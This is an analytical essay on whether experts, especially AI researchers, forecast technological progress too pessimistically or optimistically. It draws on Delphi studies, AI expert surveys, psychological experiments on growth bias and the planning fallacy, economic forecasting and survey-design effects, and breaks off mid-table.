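Solar engineers expected panels to stay expensive for longer than they did, but that doesn't show that working on solar panels made them pessimistic. Suppose the engineers had expected panels to reach $0.30 per watt in 2035 and journalists had expected it in 2045. Panels reached that price in about 2019, so both groups would have been too pessimistic, but the engineers less so. Few studies have compared both groups' answers to the same questions, and even fewer have checked those answers against what happened.

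### Tichy's study of the Austrian Delphi

In 1998 the Institute of Technology Assessment (ITA) in Vienna ran a Delphi study for the Austrian government, which wanted to know where Austria could become a leader within 15 years. A group of experts listed about 40 possible innovations in each of seven fields, such as medical technology and new materials. ITA sent each list to between 90 and 220 people who knew the field. Respondents judged how feasible, novel and important each innovation was, and how likely Austria was to take the lead in it. They also graded their own knowledge of each innovation from 1 (the best) to 5.

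The economist Gunther Tichy later compared the people who had given themselves a 1 with those who had given themselves a 2 or a 3. In *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (2002), a working paper that became a journal article in 2004, he found that the more people said they knew, the more optimistic they were. In a summary for the institute's newsletter (ITA, 2002), he describes the difference as clear in all seven fields. It was large for feasibility, novelty and importance, and smaller for Austria's chances of leading. It was larger for organisational innovations than for purely technical ones.

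Top experts from industry were more optimistic than those from universities or government in every field except medicine, where university scientists were the most optimistic. There were a few exceptions to the general pattern, such as university experts on transport and on environmentally friendly production, who showed no extra optimism.

Tichy found the same tendency in Germany's 1993 Delphi study, which used questions from Japan's national survey. Because that study was almost ten years old, he could also ask specialists which of the innovations expected within ten years had arrived. The top experts' extra optimism had proved right in a fifth of the cases and wrong in a third. In the rest, almost half, it was unclear whether the innovation had arrived, so the extra optimism could still turn out to have been right more often than wrong.

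Tichy suggests three causes. People who devote themselves to a subject find it fascinating and think it more promising than others. They underestimate difficulties they believe they can influence. They also concentrate on their own part of the work and neglect what other people must contribute before anyone can use the innovation. The third cause fits the organisational innovations well, since no expert can introduce those alone.

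Tichy's results count against the idea that insiders are especially pessimistic, but the people he compared them with were also experts, just less specialised. Participants rated their own expertise, and those who rate their own knowledge generously may be generous in their other ratings too. Tichy considers self-rating an acceptable way to choose experts, but a better test of bias would compare each person's answers on the innovations they knew best with their answers on the others.

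In the German study, the top experts were more optimistic than their less specialised colleagues, especially about innovations in the near and middle future. The difference was smaller at longer horizons. This gives some support to the idea that insiders become relatively more cautious about the more distant future, although Tichy does not report that the top experts became the more pessimistic group.

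### When AI will replace AI researchers

The 2016 ESPAI survey seems to point the other way. Some respondents forecast when machines would be able to do particular jobs better and more cheaply than people. As with the milestones, half of them named years and the other half gave probabilities. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the median answers:

| Job | Years until an even chance | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 50 years |
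|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 30% | 60% | 91.5% |
| Surgeon | 30 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 0% | 1% | 10% |

The respondents thought their own job would last much longer than the other three. They even expected its automation to come after HLMI, to which they gave an even chance within 40 years. These answers are inconsistent if people take the definitions literally, because machines that can do every task can also do AI research. When Grace and colleagues pooled the answers by region, the expected wait for the automation of AI research was 80 years among people who had studied in Europe, 124 in North America, and 109 in Asia. The Asian figure was five years longer than the same group's expected wait for the automation of every job.

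Ten years later, AI has not fully replaced AI researchers, so the typical forecast of a 0% chance by 2026 was right. But the predicted order of automation looks doubtful. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, and METR's November 2026 report found that models usually match or beat skilled people on its coding and optimisation tasks. No machine comes close to replacing a surgeon. Driverless trucks have carried freight on some Texas highways since 2025, but highway driving is only part of a truck driver's job.

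AI still does much worse at finding new ideas than at carrying them out. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. One model achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and the other 2%. If full automation took until 2041, the wait ratio would be 0.5. Full automation could come much sooner, and the respondents who gave probabilities put only a 1% chance on it happening by 2036.

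Researchers may be cautious because they know the hidden difficulties of their own work. Most people seem to think their own job is unusually safe from automation. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2016, about two-thirds of Americans expected robots and computers to do much of today's human work within 50 years, but 80% of workers expected their own job to still exist.

However, the 2016 respondents were about as cautious about machines proving publishable theorems, which was not their job, as about machines doing AI research. Overestimating how hard abstract work is for machines could explain both forecasts, since the other three jobs in the table involve handling physical things. Some respondents may also have reasoned that a machine able to do AI research would soon learn every other job, so AI research had to be among the last jobs automated.

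### Hanson's informal survey

Robin Hanson, an economist who once worked in AI, asked AI researchers he met at conferences and elsewhere how far their own subfield had come in the past twenty years, as a fraction of the distance to human ability. Most said less than 10%, according to AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*. Hanson's own earlier answer, in *AI Progress Estimate*, was 5–10% for the areas he knew best, which dealt with reasoning about probabilities.

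Hanson extrapolated from these answers by assuming a constant rate of progress. If a subfield covers 10% of the distance in twenty years, the other 90% takes another 180 years. If it covers 5%, the rest takes another 380. He concluded that human-level AI was at least a century away.

Linear extrapolation greatly underestimated AI's progress in language. At half a percentage point a year from 2012, AI would have covered only seven more percentage points by 2026. Instead, it went from producing clumsy translations to writing essays and computer programs and answering questions on almost any subject. The extrapolation has been more accurate for robotics, since machines still handle cloth and other soft objects poorly.

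The researchers had estimated only how far their subfields had come, and Hanson assumed that progress would continue at the same speed. Their estimates could have been right even if his date was far too late. It is unclear how many of them expected progress to speed up. AI Impacts' page on the survey says that only one had noticed any acceleration, but its *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* gives the share as 44% of those who answered that question.

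AI Impacts also applied Hanson's method to the 2016 ESPAI answers. The answers from all respondents implied human-level AI in 2056, while those from respondents with at least twenty years in their subfield implied 2162. The method could produce such a gap even if everyone agreed, so the gap isn't strong evidence that long experience makes people pessimistic.

Suppose two researchers agree that their subfield had covered none of the distance to its goal in 1996, 10% by 2010 and 25% by 2016. One joined in 1996 and has seen 25 points of progress in twenty years. At that rate, the remaining 75 points would take 60 years. The other joined in 2010 and has seen 15 points of progress in six years. At that rate, the rest would take 30 years. The first researcher's estimate is longer because his average includes the slow early years. But when the 2016 survey asked directly about high-level machine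 intelligence (HLMI), senior researchers did not give later dates than junior ones.

### Armstrong and Sotala's comparison

People often cite Armstrong and Sotala (2012), *How We're Predicting AI*, for the claim that experts know no more than anyone else about when human-level AI will come. Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions and found that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts' predictions and from old predictions that had already failed. Both groups most often predicted that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away.

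Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column marking predictions that relied on expert authority instead of, say, a model or a philosophical argument. An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on an expert could count as an expert. Five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed they had made an error.

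Armstrong then compared the predictions by type of forecaster, using an edited version of the data:

| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

In these data, the people most committed to building human-level AI expected it soonest, much as Tichy's top experts were more optimistic than their colleagues. But Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", and they consist of statements that people chose to make in public. Philosophers who think human-level AI is impossible may well be overrepresented compared with those who have no particular view. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a short post written on Sotala's behalf, also raises this self-selection problem and cites Michie's survey, in which only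 17 of 63 experts chose 20 years or less.

Surveys that ask both groups the same question are more useful. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, ran one in 2017 with a question almost identical to ESPAI's. Grace and colleagues cite his median dates for an even chance of HLMI as 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists. Walsh also asked readers of an online article about AI, who typically answered around 2040. By 2023, ESPAI's pooled date had moved to 2047, most of the way towards the readers' answer.

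Whether AI researchers look pessimistic depends on which outsiders they are compared with. They were more cautious than Walsh's readers, but in the 2022 tournament AI experts were less pessimistic than superforecasters. On the Forecasting Research Institute's later panel, the two groups have mostly agreed. Walsh's readers may have been right for poor reasons, such as enthusiasm for a subject they had chosen to read about. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened before, which makes them accurate on most questions but slow to expect something new.

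### Who joins a field

Researchers in a field can be optimistic even if working in it changes nobody's mind, because people are more likely to join a field if they expect it to succeed during their career. Suppose an advance is 40 years away, and that of 300 students, 100 expect it in 20 years, 100 in 40 and 100 in 60. On average the students are right. But suppose half of those who expect it in 20 years decide to work on it, along with a quarter of those who expect it in 40 and a tenth of those who expect it in 60. The field then has 85 members, who expect the advance in about 31 years on average, and 50 of them expect it in 20.

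Selection also happens within a field. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, and nine were academics. Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research, while the academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new ideas. Some company researchers said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies, so company researchers may be more optimistic partly because the companies attract optimists.

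The company researchers gave a different reason for their confidence. They had watched several generations of models improve and heard people predict limits that the next model passed. Academics often see a new model only when the public does. If insiders are the people who know the newest systems best, a junior engineer at one of the companies is more of an insider than a professor of machine learning.

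Incentives differ too. Companies have to raise money from investors, and staff who own shares gain if other people believe that great advances are close. Academics write for reviewers, who reward criticism. One of those interviewed by Field and colleagues said that a researcher who raised the idea of AI improving itself without limit risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". An academic who privately expects fast progress therefore has reason to give a later date in public. (An anonymous survey should reduce this pressure, though it can't remove the habit of scepticism.)

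AI safety researchers have an incentive to predict that powerful AI is coming soon, because that makes their work seem more urgent and attracts more money. Many also chose the subject because they already believed this. But they lose credibility if they predict a danger that doesn't appear. Their early dates for powerful AI are therefore weak evidence about what AI researchers in general expect, though those dates can still be right.

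Interviews by Field and colleagues are more useful for finding possible explanations than for measuring differences. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. Ten of the 25 came through recommendations and professional contacts, including contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers. The interviews also produced few dated forecasts that can be scored for accuracy.

### Caution and commitment

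There are good arguments that working close to a problem makes people cautious. Someone who watches a video of a robot folding a shirt sees one success, while the robot's engineer remembers the failed attempts. The engineer also knows which obstacles remain, and can't account for solutions that nobody has thought of yet. The lithography experts of 1977 made this kind of mistake when they treated the limits of existing lenses as permanent.

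Commitment to an approach can make researchers too optimistic about it. A researcher who has spent ten years on one probably chose it because it looked promising, and her reputation now depends partly on its success. She also expects to deal with many of the difficulties herself, and people tend to be too confident about things they think they control.

A researcher can be optimistic about their own project and pessimistic about other work in the field. In the 1980s, for example, an engineer developing X-ray lithography had reason to be hopeful about X-rays and pessimistic about the optical method they were meant to replace. A survey therefore needs to ask separately about the whole field and about the respondent's own project.

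One could test whether people are especially cautious about their own work by asking surgeons the questions that ESPAI asked AI researchers. The AI researchers expected AI to do surgery in 30 years and AI research in 50. If surgeons gave the same two answers, both professions would think AI research is harder to automate. If surgeons said 50 years for surgery and 30 for AI research, each profession would be placing its own job later than the other profession did. Even then, each might be right about its own work and wrong about the other's, so one would still have to wait to see when AI could do each job.

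Separating selection from experience requires following the same people over time. A university could ask students for forecasts before they choose a speciality, and again five and ten years later. If those who go into AI already expected faster progress than their classmates, that difference reflects selection. If their predicted dates then move later relative to those of classmates who chose other subjects, familiarity with the obstacles may be making them cautious. If the dates move earlier, commitment to the field or better information may be responsible. Some questions should cover advances expected within a few years, so that researchers can check whether the changes made the forecasts more accurate.

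People who leave AI companies could help to separate the effects of knowledge from those of incentives. For a year or so they know nearly as much as their former colleagues, but they gain less from optimism unless they keep their shares. The four former company researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed had mixed views on how clear the path was, but four people are too few to support a conclusion. Some may also have left because they had already changed their minds, so a proper test would need forecasts they made before deciding to leave.

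## Experiments on judging growth and distant dates

Researchers could be pessimistic about distant advances for reasons unrelated to their work, because some errors of judgement affect nearly everybody. One is underestimating compound growth, which on its own would produce roughly the pattern in the claim, with good forecasts for next year and pessimistic ones for the next decade. Another is underestimating how long one's own tasks will take, which would make people optimistic, by more years for larger goals. Psychologists have studied both errors for decades, often with students as subjects.

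### Exponential growth bias

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year. Someone who projects the first year's growth in a straight line expects it to gain 1 every year. That forecast is exactly right at one year, but at five years it gives 6 when the true figure is 32. The same mistake produces errors about dates:

| Level | Actual wait (years) | Straight-line forecast (years) | Wait ratio |
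|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 3 | 7 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 5 | 31 | 0.2 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 1,023 | 0.01 |

The wait ratio starts at 1 and falls with distance, as the claim predicts, but this can happen even if the forecaster has no opinion about the field.

The faster a quantity grows, the sooner the error becomes serious. Transistor numbers have doubled about every two years, so someone who expects next year's gain to equal last year's will be only 9% too low. METR's time horizons for AI have been doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. The same person would expect them to slightly less than double in the next year, and would be about 80% too low. Growth bias could therefore explain why AI experts have been too pessimistic even in forecasts one to three years ahead.

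In 1975 Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to extend exponential series by intuition. Two years later, Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, illustrated the difficulty with an index that goes 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 from 1971 to 1975. If it keeps growing at that rate, it will reach 22,026 in 1980. A simple model described the answers people gave in 1975:

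true growth factor = e^*b*

perceived growth factor = *α*e^(*βb*)

For most people *β* was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph, so they took account of only a small part of the exponent. *α* varied from person to person but was usually 1 or slightly more. In the example, where *b* is 1, somebody with an *α* of 1 and a *β* of 0.20 would forecast about 400 for 1980. A straight line through the last two values gives 613, so some people do worse than they would by drawing that line. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) found that longer series did not help.

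People judge falling series much better than rising ones. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students 21 falling series, allowed 30 seconds for each, and told them not to use formulas. Among the students who estimated the value in 1980, the median *β* rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter were about right. Other students estimated when the series would fall to a given level. The correct answer was always 1980, and even the students three-quarters of the way down the ranking said 1980 to 1982.

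The costs of solar panels and DNA sequencing have also been falling, so growth bias should affect forecasts of them less. Many energy models had minimum costs built in, so growth bias is probably not the main reason modellers underestimated the fall in solar costs.

*On getting it right by being wrong* (Hamann, 2022) criticises the 1975 experiment as flawed research that scientists cited more and more during the coronavirus pandemic. But later studies with quite different designs have found the same bias. For example, *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011) reports that most participants expected retirement savings to grow in a straight line over 40 years.

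In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans to guess the number of coronavirus cases in the country on each of the previous five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). On average, they guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%. These were guesses about the past, but a forecaster who misjudged future progress in the same way would be too optimistic about the near term and too pessimistic about the long term, as in Amara's law.

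In another study, Lammers and colleagues told all participants the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days. Participants then estimated what the number would be in 15 days, after five doublings. Those who first made four intermediate guesses gave final estimates 173% higher than those who answered at once. So even people who know the growth rate may fail to compound it.

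The difficulty seems specific to curves. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found that they extended straight trends precisely and with little bias. A logarithmic scale, on which each doubling takes up the same height, turns exponential growth into a straight line. In an experiment with 122 people, *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* found that predictions from logarithmic charts came close to the right answer. Engineers and AI researchers routinely use such charts, which should partly protect them from misjudging exponential growth.

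*How laypeople and experts misperceive the effect of economic growth* (Christandl and Fetchenhauer, 2009) reports four experiments in which both groups clearly underestimated the effect of growth rates above 1%, though experts did so by less. Rewards for accuracy made no difference. According to figures quoted in a blog post, *Pessimistic Bias Strikes Again?*, about nine in ten participants guessed too low when the correct answer was 238.64%, the total growth from 5% a year over 25 years. Only 10–15% gave an answer between half and twice the true figure. Adding 5% twenty-five times gives 125%, which is just inside that range, so most participants apparently guessed even less than that.

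The forecasts of the LEAP panel's AI experts resemble this somewhat. They expected METR's 80% time horizon to grow after 2026 at about a fifth of the rate they expected for the rest of that year. People in 1975 also used a fifth of the exponent. Even a straight line from the actual 1.5 hours in April 2026 through the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours for December would pass 8 hours during 2028, but they didn't expect that level until 2030. The resemblance may be a coincidence. Timmers and Wagenaar told their students to assume that nothing would stop the trend, whereas LEAP's experts had to judge for themselves whether it would continue.

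### Scores on an S-shaped curve

Benchmark scores can't grow exponentially for long, because they can't exceed 100%. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, note that most processes people call exponential have a similar limit, so a logistic curve may describe the long run better. A logistic curve rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. On this curve, the odds of success (the share of problems solved divided by the share not solved) grow by the same factor every year.

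When a score rises from 2% to 4%, the odds roughly double, as they do when it rises from 10% to 20% or from 80% to 90%. Someone who sees the rise from 2% to 4% may think of it as two points of progress, comparable to a rise from 10% to 12%. Todd says his early forecasts were too low partly because he had not fully appreciated this doubling in the odds.

The next table shows an imaginary benchmark on which the odds double every year. One forecaster extends the first year's gain in a straight line, and another does the same with the gain between years 5 and 6.

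| Year | True score | Line from years 0 and 1 | Line from years 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | | |
| 1 | 4% | 4% | |
| 3 | 14% | 8% | |
| 5 | 40% | 12% | |
| 6 | 57% | 14% | 57% |
| 8 | 84% | 17% | 91% |
| 9 | 91% | 19% | 108% |

The same habit makes the first forecaster far too pessimistic and the second too optimistic. Researchers usually design a new benchmark so that current models do badly on it, which means forecasts about it tend to start near the bottom of the curve. The 2021 MATH forecasts started there and were much too low. If forecasters more often had to predict when a score would rise from 80% to 99%, they might have a reputation for optimism.

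### The planning fallacy

People are usually too optimistic about their own projects. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy, in which people believe their own project will go to plan even though they know that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students finishing their honours theses when they would submit them. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, a wait ratio of 1.6. Only 30% finished by the date they had predicted. Fewer than half finished even by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as it possibly could.

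The real delay was even longer, because the averages leave out four students who had not submitted when the records stopped two semesters later. Still, students who expected to take longer generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times.

In later experiments, Buehler and colleagues looked for the cause of this bias. Students who thought aloud while predicting talked mostly about how they would do the task and seldom about how long earlier tasks had taken. When they explained past delays, they tended to blame temporary events outside their control. The bias disappeared when the experimenters had students connect their past experience to the new prediction.

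Applied to research, the planning fallacy implies that researchers are too optimistic about distant goals. Suppose an advance needs five steps, one after another, and the researchers allow two years for each. If every step takes 1.6 times as long as planned, the advance will take 16 years instead of ten. The error in years grows with the number of steps, while the wait ratio stays at 1.6. The ratio will rise if people leave out more steps when they plan further ahead, which seems likely. A gene therapist in 1990 could plan the next trial in detail but could hardly have allowed for the leukaemia cases that interrupted the work a decade later. One unplanned step of four years would bring the total in the example to 20 years and the ratio to 2.

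But most advances in a field come from other people's projects, and Buehler and colleagues found the opposite error when people predicted when somebody else would finish a task. These observers expected the task to take longer than it did, and made more use of that person's past record. A researcher could therefore be too optimistic about her own work and too pessimistic about her colleagues', as the engineers working on X-ray lithography may have been. However, one student's assignment is very different from a scientific field, and the observers probably knew less about the student's plans than scientists know about their rivals'.

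Deadlines also affect when people finish their work. In a classroom survey by Buehler and colleagues, students said they finished about three-quarters of their projects on the due date. Most scientific advances have no deadline, but the Human Genome Project and the chip roadmaps had public target dates, which may partly explain why their main forecasts were fairly accurate.

### Long tasks and short ones

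Professionals also run late. Moløkken and Jørgensen's *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* found that 60–80% of software projects took more work or more time than planned, with average overruns of 30–40%. A broader review, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's *From Origami to Software Development* (2012), found that people underestimated the time they needed more often than they overestimated it in engineering and management studies, but not in psychology studies.

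Many of the studies in that review found that people overestimate how long short tasks will take and underestimate how long long ones will take. If that held for research, forecasters would be pessimistic about near advances and optimistic about distant ones, which is the reverse of the claim. But Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen doubt the finding, because random error can produce at least part of it.

Take four tasks that show no overall bias:

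| Task | Forecast (days) | Actual (days) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 |
| C | 20 | 10 |
| D | 20 | 20 |

Tasks B and D each took 20 days, but their average forecast was 15, so people seem to underestimate long tasks. Tasks A and C each took 10 days and had the same average forecast, so people seem to overestimate short ones. Sorting the tasks by forecast reverses the result. C and D were each forecast to take 20 days but took 15 on average, so the long forecasts look pessimistic. A and B were each forecast to take 10 days and also took 15 on average, so the short forecasts look optimistic.

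So random error can make the data seem to support or contradict the claim, depending on how the researcher sorts them. The table of AI milestones from 2016 groups them by how long they were forecast to take, which biases the result towards the claim. Grouping tasks by how long they actually took biases the result the other way. A researcher can avoid both biases by sorting on something fixed beforehand that contains neither error, such as the number of pages in a thesis.

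Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen also point out that many studies confuse the amount of work in a task with the date of its completion. Ten hours' work can take a month if other jobs get in the way. People who forecast scientific advances are predicting dates, so they have to allow for time spent waiting for money, equipment and other people's results. The thesis study is therefore more relevant than experiments that time people at a single task. Wording also affects estimates. In *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik found that software professionals gave much lower estimates when asked how much they could complete in a given time than when asked how long the work would take.

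### Economic forecasters

Economists forecast the same quantities at several horizons and soon learn the outcomes, so there is far more evidence about how their errors change as they forecast further ahead. Ho and Mauro (2015), in *Prognosis*, examined the International Monetary Fund's economic growth forecasts for 188 countries, made between 1990 and 2007. The median forecast for the current year was roughly right. Forecasts for later years were too optimistic, increasingly so up to five years ahead.

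Ho and Mauro attribute the optimism largely to forecasters not expecting exceptional growth to fade. Historically, a country had only about a 30% chance of keeping up its past growth rate and a 70% chance of returning to the world average. For a developing country that had grown by 2.4% a year over the past decade, the IMF and the World Bank typically forecast growth of 3.1% a year for the next. A forecast that allowed for the usual return to average would have been 2.0%. Over ten years, people become 36% richer at 3.1% a year and 22% richer at 2.0%.

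These economists made the opposite mistake to the chip engineers who kept forecasting a return to a slower cycle. Expecting a fast trend to slow down would have improved forecasts for most countries, but it made forecasts for chips worse. So neither expecting a trend to slow down nor expecting it to continue is a bias in itself. Some of the IMF's forecasts were also optimistic because they assumed that governments would keep their promises of reform and that the IMF's own programmes would succeed.

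Forecasters also respond differently to news at different horizons. In *Overreaction and Forecast Horizon*, Halperin and Mazlish (2025) used surveys of professional forecasters on economic growth, inflation, consumption and investment, covering 89 countries and up to ten years ahead. Suppose forecasters raise their growth forecast from 2% to 3%. If growth in such cases usually turns out to be 3.5%, they revised too little, and if it is usually 2.5%, too much. Halperin and Mazlish found that forecasters revised too little for horizons of a year or less and too much for two years or more. The overreaction for years six to ten was more than double that for year five.

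This finding suggests that long-range forecasts are too optimistic after good news and too pessimistic after bad. It doesn't show whether forecasts are too optimistic or too pessimistic in general, because Halperin and Mazlish scaled the data in a way that removes each country's average error. They also had only the average forecast for each survey, so they could not tell whether individual forecasters overreact to news or different forecasters know different things.

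AI researchers changed their forecasts in a similar way after ChatGPT, when the ESPAI date for HLMI moved much further than the dates for narrow milestones. If researchers behave like economists, they moved the HLMI date too far and the milestone dates too little. So far, they do seem to have moved the milestone dates too little, because coding agents reached some of the 2023 milestones well ahead of the forecast dates. Nobody can check whether they moved the HLMI date too far until HLMI arrives or 2047 has passed without it.

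Economists are also overconfident about all but the very near future. Marco Del Negro of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied American forecasts of growth and inflation from 1982 to 2022. According to Slashdot's *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), when forecasters looked two to four quarters ahead, their errors were two to four times as large as their stated uncertainty. When they looked less than three months ahead, they overestimated their errors.

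Overconfidence can look like pessimism, even though it isn't a bias in either direction. Suppose a researcher forecasts twenty advances and correctly gives each an even chance of arriving within 20 years. But she is too sure of that date, so she gives each a 5% chance of arriving within ten years, when the real chance is 25%, and a 95% chance of arriving within 40 years, when the real chance is 75%. She would expect one arrival in the first ten years, and there would be about five. By year 40 she would expect 19, and there would be about 15. She would look pessimistic at first and optimistic later, although her median forecasts were right. Adding up all the stated probabilities solves the problem of censoring but doesn't correct for overconfidence.

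### From students and economists to scientists

Growth bias probably affects scientists less than it did the students. A scientist can spend an hour on a forecast, do the calculation and plot the data on a logarithmic scale. Chip engineers did extend exponential trends, and their errors came from getting the rate wrong. But *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* notes that researchers have found the bias even in people with an advanced mathematical education. Someone filling in a survey may also answer by intuition, particularly if the question asks for a date and shows no data.

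The planning fallacy should apply well to a scientist's own project, since an honours thesis is a small piece of research. It should apply less well to forecasts about a whole field, where many groups are trying different approaches and only one has to succeed. The economists' experience is the most like that of scientists, but they forecast economies that they don't build, and economic growth tends to return to its average, which growth in computing power, for example, has not done. Economists also see new results every quarter, while a scientist who forecasts twenty years ahead may have retired before the answer is known.

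In the missing experiment, scientists would forecast quantities from their own field at several time horizons, and the experimenters would compare their answers with those of scientists from other fields. To avoid waiting years for results, the experimenters could use old measurements, such as the accuracy of clocks or the strength of magnets. They would show participants the first ten years of each series and ask for the values one, five and fifteen years later. Only half the participants, chosen at random, would be told what the numbers represented.

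If scientists were equally pessimistic about the distant values with and without the labels, the cause would be the way people read curves. If the labels made specialists more pessimistic but not scientists from other fields, the likely cause would be the specialists' knowledge of the obstacles. The collection would have to include series that levelled off, as clock speeds did, because otherwise anyone who always expected growth to continue would look like an excellent forecaster. It would also have to exclude any series whose outcome the participants already knew, such as Moore's law.

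## How to ask researchers for timelines

Researchers' answers depend partly on how a survey words the question. In AI surveys, the wording can shift the predicted date by decades, an effect as large as any bias people have used those surveys to look for.

### Tasks and occupations, years and probabilities

In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the pooled forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task, called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), by 2047. The forecast for "full automation of labor", which covers every occupation, did not reach 50% until 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. Yet Grace and colleagues found that respondents to the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys put it more than sixty years later.

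The order of the questions may explain part of the gap. Before estimating when all occupations would be automated, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, shop workers, surgeons and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. That exercise brings the hardest cases to mind, and the HLMI question included no such exercise. A survey could test this by asking half the respondents about all occupations without the earlier questions.

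People also misread the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the survey told respondents to ignore adoption. Language models drafted most of that RAND report, but its human authors checked it. If they missed the instruction, some hurried respondents probably did too.

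The format of the answer matters too. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the median answers, before any processing, from the half of ESPAI's respondents who named years and the half who gave probabilities:

| Question | People who named years | People who gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
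| Full automation | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

One possible reason for the difference is that researchers asked to name years have to say when the advance becomes 90% likely, even if they doubt it will ever happen, whereas those asked for probabilities can answer 0% for all three dates.

After Grace and colleagues had fitted curves to the answers, the wait for an even chance of HLMI was 17 years among people who named years and 34 among those who gave probabilities. Suppose machines reach HLMI in 2040, and full automation with it. The same survey would then show researchers to have been exactly right or far too pessimistic:

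| Forecast from 2023 | Forecast wait (years) | Wait ratio if both arrive in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, people who named years | 17 | 1.0 |
| HLMI, both formats pooled | 24 | 0.7 |
| HLMI, people who gave probabilities | 34 | 0.5 |
| Full automation, both formats pooled | 93 | 0.2 |

The 2016 milestone forecasts are slight evidence for asking researchers to name years, since those who did were about right overall as of early 2023. But AI was advancing quickly, and in a stalled field, the other half's later dates would have looked more accurate.

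Wording can matter even more for unlikely events. In a 2023 survey about human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 5% when respondents wrote a percentage, but one in 15 million when they completed "1 in ___" after seeing examples such as the chance of a lightning strike.

### From three answers to a pooled curve

ESPAI's respondents gave only three numbers for each advance, and AI Impacts turned these into a curve. A respondent who gave the median answers for HLMI, for example, would have said 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50. AI Impacts used the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at 0% on the day of the survey and rise towards 100%. Each curve is defined by two numbers, its shape and its scale, which stretches it along the time axis. A computer chooses both to minimise the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the three stated probabilities. For this respondent,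 a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 17 years give about 10%, 50% and 88% at the three dates.

Other people's answers fit badly because a curve with two adjustable numbers can't usually pass through three points. In one of Adamczewski's examples, a respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. That cut the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in five thousand. He informally estimates that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor. But the pooled result hardly changed when he used curves that pass through all three points.

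The next step is to combine the curves. Averaging the dates would be hopeless, because a few people name enormous numbers. (The average answer for an even chance of full automation was about 784,000 years.) AI Impacts instead averages everybody's probability for each year. Adamczewski prefers the median probability for each year, and an example with three imaginary researchers shows the difference:

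| Year | First | Second | Third | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 50% | 5% | 0% | 18% | 5% |
| 2043 | 80% | 40% | 2% | 41% | 40% |
| 2063 | 98% | 85% | 10% | 64% | 85% |
| 2103 | 100% | 99% | 30% | 76% | 99% |

At first the optimist pulls the average above the median, and later the sceptic holds it below. Neither extreme view moves the median, so its curve is steeper and suggests more confidence. Adamczewski found this pattern for HLMI, full automation and all four occupations. He has little confidence that the median is the better choice, and the example suggests why. One sceptic can delay the average's 80% date by decades, but the median can hide that a third of the group disagrees.

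His largest change was to combine the HLMI and full automation answers, giving them equal weight:

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
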